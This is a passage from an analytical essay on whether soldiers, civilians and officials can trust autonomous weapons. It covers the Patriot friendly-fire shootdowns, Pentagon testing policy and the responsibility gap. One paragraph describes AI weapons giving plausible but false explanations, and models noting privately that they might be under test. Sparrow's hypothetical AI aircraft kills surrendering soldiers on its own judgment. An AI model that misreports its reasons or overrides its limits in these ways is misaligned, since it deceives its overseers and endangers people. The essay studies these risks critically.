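Roff and Danks suggest three changes that might let soldiers develop the trust they need, and say that armed forces may have to make all three. One is to give the weapon a specialist handler, as military dogs have. Dogs are a good comparison in some ways. Nobody can read a dog's mind, and dogs sometimes disobey, but armies have long trusted them because their handlers know them well.

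Wood thinks handlers should work with a weapon from the start of its training, learn what data its developers used, and try to trick it or break it. They would deploy with it, decide when it was safe to use, and afterwards help technicians find out what went wrong. Because armies can't always stop to check the data, he wants handlers to develop reliable gut feelings about when the weapon is likely to fail.

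The gut feelings that handlers rely on with dogs may not work for software. A handler can see that a dog is frightened or overexcited, but a weapon that fails because of bad training data, or because an enemy is jamming or deceiving it, may look the same as usual. Armies may also run one program on hundreds of machines, so that a fault appears in all of them at once, whereas other dogs don't repeat one dog's mistake. Developers also update software, so a handler who has spent two years learning how a weapon behaves may have to start again.

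Familiarity can also make people more trusting without improving their predictions. Wood says that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. He concludes that trust depends more on familiarity than on technical knowledge. But he concedes in a footnote that owners aren't always as good as experts at predicting what their pets will do. If so, handlers might overtrust the weapons they know best.

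Soldiers' attachment to their robots is a further risk. Wood quotes a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who brought in a broken robot with tears in his eyes and asked whether the repair shop could put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another soldier reportedly ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Armies use these robots partly so that soldiers won't have to take such risks. Wood suggests letting a handler keep the same program as it moves between machines, so that losing a machine wouldn't mean losing a partner. This might help, but he also wants handlers to regard weapons as collaborators while remembering that they aren't agents, which may be hard under fire.

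An excellent handler may be able to trust the weapon, but the rest of the unit still has to trust either the weapon or the handler. Roff and Danks's second suggestion is for everyone to train with the weapon, in basic training or on low-stakes missions. Soldiers would certainly learn a lot about how it behaves in those conditions, but the reason for wanting interpersonal trust was that training can't include every situation. Soldiers who train together can understand each other even in new situations, because each interprets the others by analogy with himself. If a private hesitates before throwing a grenade, the others have a fair idea why, but if a weapon hesitates, they may have no idea or may wrongly assume a human reason. So shared training seems likely to extend trust based on predictability rather than produce interpersonal trust.

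The third suggestion is a new process for developing and buying weapons, so that everyone involved understands them and their uses. Roff said in an interview with the Carnegie Council that the best machine in the world won't work as its designers intended if an organisation isn't culturally prepared to use it and doesn't train its operators well. But even a weapon's developers may not understand it if nobody can say what its trained model has learned. Danks proposes, more modestly, that developers find ways to tell users in which contexts a system will work and in which it probably won't. An army could require this in its contracts. A list of contexts would help soldiers avoid sending the weapon where nobody can predict its behaviour, though it wouldn't explain why the weapon acts as it does.

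### Weapons that give their reasons

Language models can give reasons for their actions in plain language, which few machines could do in 2018. Suppose a weapon lets a truck pass and reports that it detected children in the back. A soldier would understand sparing the truck for that reason, so the report seems to supply the "why" that Roff and Danks said was missing.

The weapon's explanation is accurate only if the children affected its decision. A language model learns to write what people write, and a person who had spared the truck would very likely mention the children. The weapon might have held its fire because dust hid the truck's outline and still have produced the same explanation. Like the skin program that responded to surgical ink, it would have responded to the wrong feature, but it would also have given a convincing false reason.

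People also misdescribe their own motives, and Wood says that we trust other people even though we can't see into their minds. But a sergeant can compare a private's explanation with months of his behaviour and with how she would have felt in his place, while she may have nothing to compare a weapon's explanation with. Like Durán and Jongsma, Wood points out that people would have to trust the explanations too. He thinks that a weapon that gives wrong or misleading explanations may lose more trust than one that gives none, because soldiers can take the lack of an explanation as an honest sign that they have to judge for themselves. Explanations might also lead a handler to dismiss a well-founded suspicion.

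Stated reasoning can contain real information, as it did when the models in the OpenAI and Apollo Research study wrote that they might be in a test. But models don't always write such things down. So a soldier who reads a weapon's reasoning may learn some of what influenced the weapon, but can't rule out an influence just because it is missing from the reasoning.

Armies could test the reasons a weapon gives. Trainers could show it the same truck in the same dust without the children. Better still, they could ask it in advance what it would do if an ambulance parked beside the truck, and then park one there. If its answers kept matching its behaviour in situations new to it, soldiers would have grounds to rely on its answers in other new situations. This would serve much of the purpose for which Roff and Danks wanted interpersonal trust, but it would be based on a record of successful predictions,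 as predictability-based trust is.

A weapon's stated confidence is easier to check than the reasons it gives. Devitt wants weapons to report how much they know and how certain they are, and to act accordingly. She describes a drone that normally identifies targets using its own cameras, a human operator and other intelligence. If an enemy cut its communications and left it with only the cameras, it might have to withdraw. Trainers can test a drone's confidence by counting how often it is right, since it should correctly identify about 90 per cent of the targets it is 90 per cent sure about.

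Neither reasons nor confidence would protect a weapon from false information. Devitt also imagines a soldier in a tank whose data feed shows civilians in front of a building. An enemy has faked the feed, but civilians happen to be there. An autonomous weapon in the soldier's place could accurately report its reason for holding fire, but that reason would not help anyone predict what it would do next time.

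### The people on the other side of the weapon

Soldiers can at least train with a weapon on their own side. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2011 that civilians would not be able to trust military robots at all, and that armies would lose wars as a result. He was writing about counter-insurgency, in which armed groups hide among the population and an army can't win by firepower alone. It also has to win people's "hearts and minds", which Simpson takes to mean earning their trust.

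Like Ryan, Simpson distinguishes trusting someone from predicting what they will do. A villager who trusts a soldier relies on him to take her into account. She would be foolish to do so without evidence, and Simpson thinks the most important kind of trust is based on evidence of good character. A person of good character has a settled sense of what matters and enough judgement to act on it sensibly. He argues that robots would follow rules instead, and that this would sooner or later lead them to do something perverse that no sensible person would do. The villager therefore can't rationally trust them.

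Engineers might one day build a robot with good character. Simpson argued that such a robot would matter morally as a soldier does. People would care about it and hold it responsible, so sending it to be destroyed in a soldier's place would no longer avoid a morally significant loss.

His other argument is about the government that sends the robots. A government that risks its soldiers' lives shows that it means to stay. Robots are expendable, so a government can easily send them and withdraw them. Villagers who help the army today may face the insurgents alone next year, and they would be unwise to trust a government that has risked so little. Simpson saw some reason to be glad about this, because the losses war brings help to make it a last resort.

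The argument about character faces several objections. Villagers rarely have much evidence about foreign soldiers' characters. They see men who obey orders and face punishment if they don't, and they may rely on them for that reason. The women in Potter's example rely on their sexist employer in the same way, and Simpson could say, as Ryan does, that this kind of reliance isn't trust. But then the villagers may not trust human soldiers either, and robots would be no worse. One of Simpson's critics adds that civilians judge the force as a whole more than its individual members, and that they may not even want soldiers of good character. Someone who expects the army to shoot insurgents on sight might be disappointed by a conscientious soldier who tried to capture them.

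It also isn't clear that a villager needs more than predictability. She wants to know that she can drive to market, carry a spade and let her sons out after dark without being killed. A machine that never attacked anyone who did these things would be more use to her than a kindly soldier who sometimes panicked. But she would have to know the machine's rules. If the army published them, insurgents could use them to pass as civilians, and if it kept them secret, she could learn them only from seeing whom the machine killed. She has the same problem with human soldiers, but it is milder because she can guess what they will find threatening from what she would find threatening herself.

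The argument about commitment depends on how people interpret robots, which nobody can settle by reasoning alone. A government that loses no soldiers is under less pressure at home to withdraw, so villagers might reasonably expect its robots to stay longer. Simpson also assumes that counter-insurgency depends on winning civilians' trust. Many soldiers believe this, but there is surprisingly little evidence for it at the level of whole wars.

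Simpson's practical conclusion doesn't depend entirely on his theory of trust. In *Robots as weapons in just wars*, Schulzke (2011) defends military robots and thinks they can show at least as much restraint as human soldiers, but warns against using them in counter-insurgency because they may alienate local people and escalate the fighting. In a US Department of Defense podcast, the philosopher Robert Sparrow says that the implications of AI for winning hearts and minds are not straightforward, and mentions better targeting as one reason. Simpson also did not think that the argument made autonomous weapons immoral. In 2016, he and Vincent Müller defended the weapons as morally permissible in *Just War and Robots' Killings*.

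### Trusted by whom, to do what to whom

Most official discussions of trust leave out civilians. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) examines American, British and Australian defence documents about robots and AI. It argues that the language of trust helps armed forces adopt these technologies while drawing attention away from whom they will use them against, and for what purpose. The paper builds on Maja Zehfuss's argument that talk of ethics has made war seem more legitimate instead of making it less violent.

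A British strategy calls trust "a fundamental, cross-cutting enabler of any large-scale use of AI", and says an immediate challenge is to keep ethical issues and questions of trust from impeding legitimate development. An American strategy says trust enables rapid adoption. The Australian navy states that it "will develop trusted autonomous capabilities", as if their trustworthiness were already certain. An American naval committee predicted that adversaries would tolerate less trust in their systems than the United States does. Devitt, who has worked on ethical AI for Australian defence, said in an interview that Australia should be "a strong, powerful, terrifying goodie".

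According to *Trusting technology to wage war*, armed forces want their personnel to trust these systems enough to use them, the public to trust the forces enough to permit this, and allies to trust the forces enough to cooperate. None of these groups is likely to be near the target. This is the strongest point in favour of the critique, because an army could gain all the trust it wants without asking whether people in the war zone have any reason to share it.

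The evidence for the critique's larger claim is weaker. The paper concentrates on documents that use the language of trust, so it can't show how large a part trust plays in military thinking generally. Documents about technology also don't usually name the enemies a country intends to fight, and governments may discuss that elsewhere. The paper acknowledges that it hasn't traced how this language affects military decisions or how its audiences receive it. Ryan's worry that talk of trustworthy machines lets companies escape blame similarly lacks evidence about the effects of such talk. The officers Lushenko studied also took civilian deaths into account, since they trusted a system less when it killed more civilians.

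Still, whether people should trust a weapon can depend on whom it is for. Wood observes that a drone that is very good at killing might be trustworthy to a unit fighting another army but not to peacekeepers, because their missions differ. An official who calls a weapon "trusted" without naming its mission or the people it might kill by mistake therefore leaves out information people need to judge the claim.

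## Whether testing can justify trusting a weapon

An army that calls a weapon trusted could support the claim with test results. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article for *Technology and Society*, that armies would be obliged to use a weapon that identified targets better than people do. This is the strongest case for trusting a weapon apart from its operator, because the weapon only has to make fewer mistakes than the person it replaces, and it can do that without understanding or caring about anything.

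### Certification instead of control

People make fatal mistakes about targets. In 1994 American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller on a radar plane had cleared the Black Hawks to enter the zone, but a colleague on the same plane, who was talking to the fighters, didn't know. One investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but the Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps.

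Campaigners against autonomous weapons usually demand "meaningful human control" over them. Cummings thinks this phrase is too vague, because it could mean that a person launches the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away, or that someone watches it until impact and can call off the attack. People in these positions are often rushed, stressed and short of information, so she doubts their control is worth much. She proposes "meaningful human certification" instead.

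Under Cummings's proposal, a senior commander would certify that the target was legitimate and say under what conditions the weapon could attack it. The manufacturer and the armed service buying the weapon would have to certify its design. They would need to prove in rigorous tests that it was "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances" at identifying targets, responding to unexpected events and respecting the rules of engagement, which say when forces may fire. They would also have to show that it could resist hacking. Cummings wants international standards for certification and an end to the legal protection that American manufacturers have when their weapons cause accidents in battle. A soldier could then trust a certified weapon without knowing who had launched it, but commanders and manufacturers would still have to answer for it.

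Cummings thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets her standard against buildings and other fixed, well-mapped targets. It can fly more than 1,000 miles and strike with an accuracy of about a metre. But people choose the building, so a Tomahawk used this way isn't an autonomous weapon like the Phalanx gun. It would also have hit the embassy, because it would have flown accurately to the wrong coordinates. In 2019 Cummings thought no weapon was close to meeting her standard against moving targets. Image-recognition programs could fail to recognise a school bus lying on its side, and battlefields are full of vehicles in odd positions. Such programs have improved since then, but her more basic complaint was that engineers couldn't predict when one would make a mistake.

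The accidents she describes show that trained people sometimes kill the wrong people, but not how often, since nobody counted the times when a pilot looked at a friendly helicopter and held fire. So we also can't use them to judge how good a weapon would have to be. To compare people with a weapon, testers would have to give both the same cases. They would also need to reproduce the fear and confusion behind many human mistakes, or the people would do better in the test than they do in war.

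### When almost every vehicle is civilian

Even a weapon that did very well in such tests could mostly attack civilians. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weapon searches an area containing 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are military. It detects 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilian ones. On average it flags 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 military vehicles and 0.02 × 990 = 19.8 civilian ones, so only about a third of the vehicles it flags are military.

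This weapon classifies 98 per cent of vehicles correctly, but most of the vehicles it attacks are civilian. There are so many civilian vehicles that a small error rate produces more false targets than there are real ones to find. On a test range where half of the 1,000 vehicles were military, the same weapon would flag 475 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so 98 per cent of its targets would be legitimate. That figure alone would badly mislead an officer about what the weapon would do in an area with 10 military vehicles. For nine in ten of its targets there to be military, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 940 civilian vehicles.

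A weapon could be more accurate than people and still have this problem. Suppose that soldiers found the same share of military vehicles as the weapon but wrongly flagged 4 per cent of civilian ones. Fewer than one in five of their targets would be military. The weapon would do much better than that, but it would still attack two civilian vehicles for every military one. Cummings would also require the weapon to respect the rules of engagement, which might forbid attacks at that ratio. But the ratio depends on how many civilians are on the road that day, which nobody can certify in advance.

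A flagged vehicle also becomes less likely to be military as the weapon destroys more military vehicles. If the weapon were used again when only one military vehicle was left among 1,000, it would flag about 21 vehicles, at most one of them military.

### From the test range to the battlefield

The detection and error rates in this example would come from tests, and they might not hold in a war. Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot air defence battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. Jeffrey Ding describes the cause in *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents. A timing error made the battery's computer less precise the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer running for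 so long. The battery would have worked well in a test where the crew restarted the computer as often as the specialists expected. Ding also cites Rebecca Slayton's finding that missile defences need very different software settings in field tests and in real use, so the tests may not cover the version soldiers depend on.

An enemy makes matters worse by adapting to the weapon. A mole doesn't change to evade a skin program, but a commander who has lost vehicles to a weapon will try to work out how it found them. Suppose he hides his ten vehicles well enough that the weapon detects only half of them. It would still flag about 20 civilian vehicles, so only about a fifth of its targets would now be military. Each attack would be more likely to hit civilians, even though he hadn't tricked the weapon into attacking any particular vehicle.

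The army could respond by changing the software, but every change weakens the evidence from earlier tests. If it leaves the software alone, the enemy has longer to learn its weaknesses. Testers can rerun old cases after an update to check that nothing has broken, but passing them gives little evidence of how the new version will handle the tactics that made the update necessary.

A weapon's error rate also doesn't fully measure its risk. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) points out that the damage depends on how long a weapon goes on failing before someone can correct it. An operator who must approve each shot can stop the weapon after one mistake. A weapon that doesn't wait for approval might keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons with the same fault might do so at the same time. Two weapons could therefore make the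 same number of mistakes on average, even though one is far more likely to cause a massacre. Scharre thinks better testing can reduce this risk but not eliminate it, because a complex weapon can interact with its surroundings in more ways than anyone could check.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, has an unusually well documented record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it is an autonomous weapon under human supervision, because it fires unless an operator stops it.

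John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for decades, tells its history in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to misidentify. The Army told crews not to use the automatic mode when it introduced Patriot in the 1980s. But in 1991 Iraq's ballistic missiles came too fast for people to handle each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic. The Army was delighted with the results and came to rely on this mode, while giving its crews less training and experience. Hawley warned against this in an unpublished paper in 1992.

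On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry. The Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The computer had classified the Tornado as one because its flight path met the criteria and it hadn't replied to an electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The flight path criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder, which should have replied to the signal, had probably lost power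 without its crew knowing.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery and had a poor picture of who else was flying. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted way of identifying friendly aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practised on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

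Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready, which was meant to give commanders a chance to check the target again. On 2 April a battery near Karbala reported an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist. Ding says Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft. A second battery then reported a missile. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command found that these reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. But if the radars were interfering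 with each other, the second report was hardly independent of the first.

Hawley says that an officer at battalion headquarters then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". The officer only wanted to prepare, but didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile, but it did find a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed. According to Central Command's published summary, however, the command centre ordered the launch. If Hawley is right, the precaution taken after the first shootdown contributed to the next one, because the officer thought someone would still have to decide whether to fire.

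### Blaming the machine or the crew

The official inquiries mostly declined to blame the crews. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that Central Command found the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed their rules and had not been negligent. Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight. Central Command decided against disciplinary action, although *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* (NBC News) reports that Central Command's inquiry also found violations of standard launch procedures.

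In the Tornado case, the computer applied the criteria that people had given it, so blaming the machine instead would be too simple. Patriot also performed its main task very well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reports that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, Patriot fulfilled the contract to stop missiles but not the one to leave friendly aircraft alone.

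The board's figures are a real example of the base-rate problem. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, which is roughly one for every 20,000 sorties, but two of the 11 targets it fired at were friendly. By the 3/n bound, the Army would have needed about 60,000 independent trials without a mistake to show beforehand that the rate per sortie was this low, and the coalition flew fewer sorties than that in the whole campaign.

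A test can justify trust in a weapon only if somebody is able and willing to reject a weapon that fails it. Ding quotes Paul Scharre's finding that operational testing had identified the risk of the Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that nobody had corrected the problem or included it in the crews' training. Friendly aircraft had also failed to identify themselves properly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed this. Ding blames the way armed forces buy software. Soldiers typically try it only near the end of development, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Hawley told him about an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army gave the panel to soldiers anyway because it had already paid for it.

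Investigators can miss this if they concentrate on the last few minutes. Ding notes that the official report on how the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions the company that developed the ship's combat system. The Army's study of Patriot began by investigating the operators' vigilance but ended by warning against blaming them too much.

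The experts disagreed about the remedy. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot. Hawley didn't object, but he thinks people are very bad at supervising a machine that is nearly always right, and experiments on automation bias suggest the same. A general described the job to him as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by "one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that a weapon with an inadequately trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever the policy. He wants crews to train on difficult cases so that they learn when they can trust the system.

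After the shootdowns, the Army began teaching crews to question Patriot's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Certifying only the weapon's design, or running tests without surprises, would not reveal these mistakes.

The human check also had a drawback. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

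### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The 2023 version requires realistic tests of whether a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must keep to the area and time its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask an operator what to do. After a software change, testers must check that the weapon's safety features still work, and they must test the weapon again if machine learning changes how it operates.

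On paper, these rules address most of the obstacles described above. But the directive doesn't set a maximum error rate or a minimum number of trials. It requires a standard of testing that fits the consequences of a mistaken attack, so officials have to decide how much evidence is enough.

Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before soldiers receive them. Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 version added a flowchart for these decisions and a working group to oversee the process. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from review but must still be tested. This exemption makes sense for a gun with as long a record as the Phalanx's, but Patriot's history shows that a supervised,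 defensive weapon can still endanger friendly forces.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requiring annual reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline fell in early September, so the 2023 requirements may already be out of date or may soon be. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American and allied forces. He asked what would reduce the risk if the new version shortened testing or put weapons into service faster.

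The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is supposed to judge weapons independently of the services that buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 46, about half the previous number. *Under new management* (Williams 2026) reports that he has more recently created a post to manage unmanned offensive and defensive systems. This may improve how the Pentagon runs these programmes, but a manager responsible for delivering weapons can't replace independent testers.

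### Evidence from use

Good combat records could make up for some of the weaknesses of tests, but few are public. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials would not say which weapons had been or would be reviewed under the directive. Outsiders therefore can't compare a weapon's performance with what its reviewers expected.

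Newer weapons that use AI may have no American combat record. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The article also describes targeting guidance, revised in April, that says future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". If the official was right, commanders who adopted such systems would have to rely almost entirely on tests.

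Most of what is publicly known about Patriot comes from the armed forces or people who worked for them. The Defense Science Board published only a summary of its classified report. Hawley is very critical, but he was an Army employee. The British board was the most independent, because it was investigating the deaths of British airmen, yet it depended on the US Army for much of its evidence. Ding is an outside scholar, but he relied largely on official investigations and other people's accounts.

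The accidents that are thoroughly investigated are also not typical. After the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024, the Navy produced a 152-page report. According to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, the Navy blamed missteps, rushed training and failed equipment, much the same mixture as in 2003. An armed force knows when it has lost one of its own aircraft, and the pilot's family and colleagues will ask why. If an autonomous weapon destroys a farmer's truck in enemy territory, there may be no inquiry, and biased strike records of the kind Holbrook and colleagues describe may count the mistake as a success.

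## Whether a reliable weapon would be enough

Suppose testers overcame these difficulties and showed that an autonomous weapon attacked the wrong people less often than soldiers did. Cummings thinks armies would then have to use it. Some philosophers think using it would still be wrong, either because nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths it caused, or because something that can't understand the value of a life shouldn't decide to end one.

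### Machines without fear or anger

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he points out that a machine doesn't need to protect itself, may have better sensors than a person, and feels no fear or anger that could distort its judgment. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may fire on a family car that fails to stop. A machine could let the car come closer and look again, because the army would lose only equipment if the car contained a bomb.

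Arkin says in *Lethal Autonomous Robots and the Plight of the Noncombatant* (2016) that there could be a "moral imperative" to use such machines if they killed fewer civilians than soldiers would. If soldiers would wrongly kill 40 civilians in a campaign and the weapon would kill 10, an army that chose not to use the weapon would be accepting 30 extra deaths.

In a published debate, Arkin says machines should replace soldiers only in high-intensity wars between states and on specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. On such missions a machine would need only what he calls bounded morality, the ability to keep to moral standards in the situations its makers designed it for. He also warns against deploying the weapons hastily.

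The 10 civilians the weapon kills may not be among the 40 that soldiers would have killed. They might include a farmer carrying a long tool, whom any soldier would have recognised and spared. He could fairly object that the lower total did nothing for him. Simpson and Müller note that defenders of these weapons have mostly argued from consequences, whereas just war theory assumes that rights can't simply be added up. Arkin's numbers are therefore a strong reason to use the weapon, but they don't settle the matter for anyone who accepts that theory.

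Obeying the law might not be enough either. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* about a little girl in Afghanistan who circled his sniper team with her goats and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. Scharre and his comrades didn't shoot her, but a weapon that attacked everyone it legally could might have. Arkin could reply that an army can give a weapon stricter rules than the law requires, and that a machine can follow them with less at stake because it has no life to lose. But somebody would have to think of cases like the girl's in advance.

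### Looking for someone to blame

Robert Sparrow's objection would apply even to a weapon that rarely made mistakes. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he argues that an army can't fight justly unless someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes. Robillard (2017) explains in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* that this argument is meant to show that the weapons are wrong in principle, unlike worries that they will spread or that governments will abuse them.

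Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI bombing a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned or mistaken them for a threat. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom a court could try for the aircraft's attack.

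A court could try the programmers of an autonomous aircraft if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft sometimes chose the wrong targets, in which case the army took the risk. And if the aircraft learns from experience, it may do things that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers for those things would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

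Armies would prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when a shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for the weapons that existed when he wrote. But if the aircraft, unlike a shell, really chooses its targets, a court would be punishing the officer for a decision he didn't control.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine. Sparrow thinks that nothing can be morally responsible unless people could punish it, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. The machine's suffering would have to matter morally, so that if we punished it and it turned out to be innocent, we would feel we had seriously wronged it. Such a machine would be a moral person and, like Simpson's robot of good character, no more expendable than a soldier.

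Sparrow concludes that there would be a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm because a machine made the choice. In his view, the army would treat the officer unjustly by blaming him anyway, but blaming nobody would treat the dead like vermin. Sparrow thinks their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were.

This argument depends on the aircraft having something like purposes of its own, whereas a weapon that searches a road for vehicles matching a profile doesn't decide that prisoners are too expensive. An essay from the Oxford Uehiro Centre argues that when the kind of autonomous weapon most people have in mind commits a war crime, at least one person can usually be held responsible. Blame will be unclear for some accidents, but the essay says that is no reason to use guns and missiles instead.

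Sparrow also considers the programmers and the officer separately, but each might deserve part of the blame. Marcus Schulzke proposed in 2013 that commanders and developers should share the blame according to how much each contributed. This helps when the developers tested the weapon badly and the officer sent it to a crowded town, but if everyone acted reasonably, there is no blame to share.

If the officer knows that a reliable weapon wrongly attacks one civilian vehicle in a thousand, she can weigh that risk much as a gunner weighs the chance that a shell will fall short. Sparrow denies that predictability is enough, and compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child assassin might be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height, but the adult who sent the child doesn't control whom the child kills. This is a poor example for his purpose, because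 most people would blame that adult more than they would blame whoever dropped the bomb. Sparrow could say that the adult is to blame for sending the child and not for the particular killing, but the adult would still bear a great deal of blame.

### Accepting the blame beforehand

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could write a "blank check" before the weapon was used, accepting responsibility for whatever it did even if this agreement was his only connection to what happened. A defence minister might do so on taking office.

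Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard object that a person who takes the blame only because of his position may be a scapegoat. In 2022 they proposed a more demanding arrangement, which they call a moral gambit. They think we can normally hold people responsible for a result if they intended it, caused it, understood what might follow and had a choice. An adaptive weapon can do things nobody intended or foresaw, even when it is working properly. The people who design, build or launch it can still find out how it works and where it may fail, do all they can to limit the danger, and gamble by freely accepting responsibility for everything it does, including what they couldn't foresee.

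Taddeo and Blanchard allow people to take this gamble with non-lethal weapons but not with lethal ones, because it would put other people's lives at stake. Civilians have a right not to be attacked. Enemy soldiers may have given up their right not to be killed, but Taddeo and Blanchard say the soldiers did so on the understanding that any killing would be intentional and within the norms of war.

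The gambit largely answers Sparrow's worry about the officer. If she understood the risk and could have refused to take it, she can hardly call the blame unfair, though in an army she may not really be free to refuse. The gambit does less for the relatives of the men who were trying to surrender. The officer could tell them that she was responsible, but she might have no reason to give if they asked why the weapon had attacked.

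An officer who promises to accept moral responsibility might still never face a court. In *Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a Future of Life Institute interview, the philosopher Peter Asaro says that nobody can be convicted of a war crime without intent. Heather Roff adds that recklessness and negligence are sometimes not enough to hold anyone responsible. Asaro, who campaigns against the weapons, also points out that people injured by a self-driving car can sue its manufacturer, while international law gives the victims of bombs and missiles no such right.

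The restriction to non-lethal weapons is harder to defend. An officer who sends exhausted soldiers to search a village is also gambling with other people's lives, and if the weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, sending soldiers is the worse gamble. Taddeo and Blanchard could reply that soldiers, unlike the weapon, are responsible for what they do. That is a real difference, but the gambit was supposed to solve the problem of responsibility, so that problem can't also be the reason for forbidding the gambit.

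Taddeo and Blanchard also classify a weapon by its user's purpose. If the user means only to destroy equipment, the weapon counts as non-lethal. The Patriot batteries of 2003 seem to fit this definition, because their crews believed they were stopping missiles, yet the batteries killed three airmen. They say that armies must reduce the risk of such deaths as far as they can, but a weapon's purpose is a poor guide to the size of that risk.

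### Dying by a machine's choice

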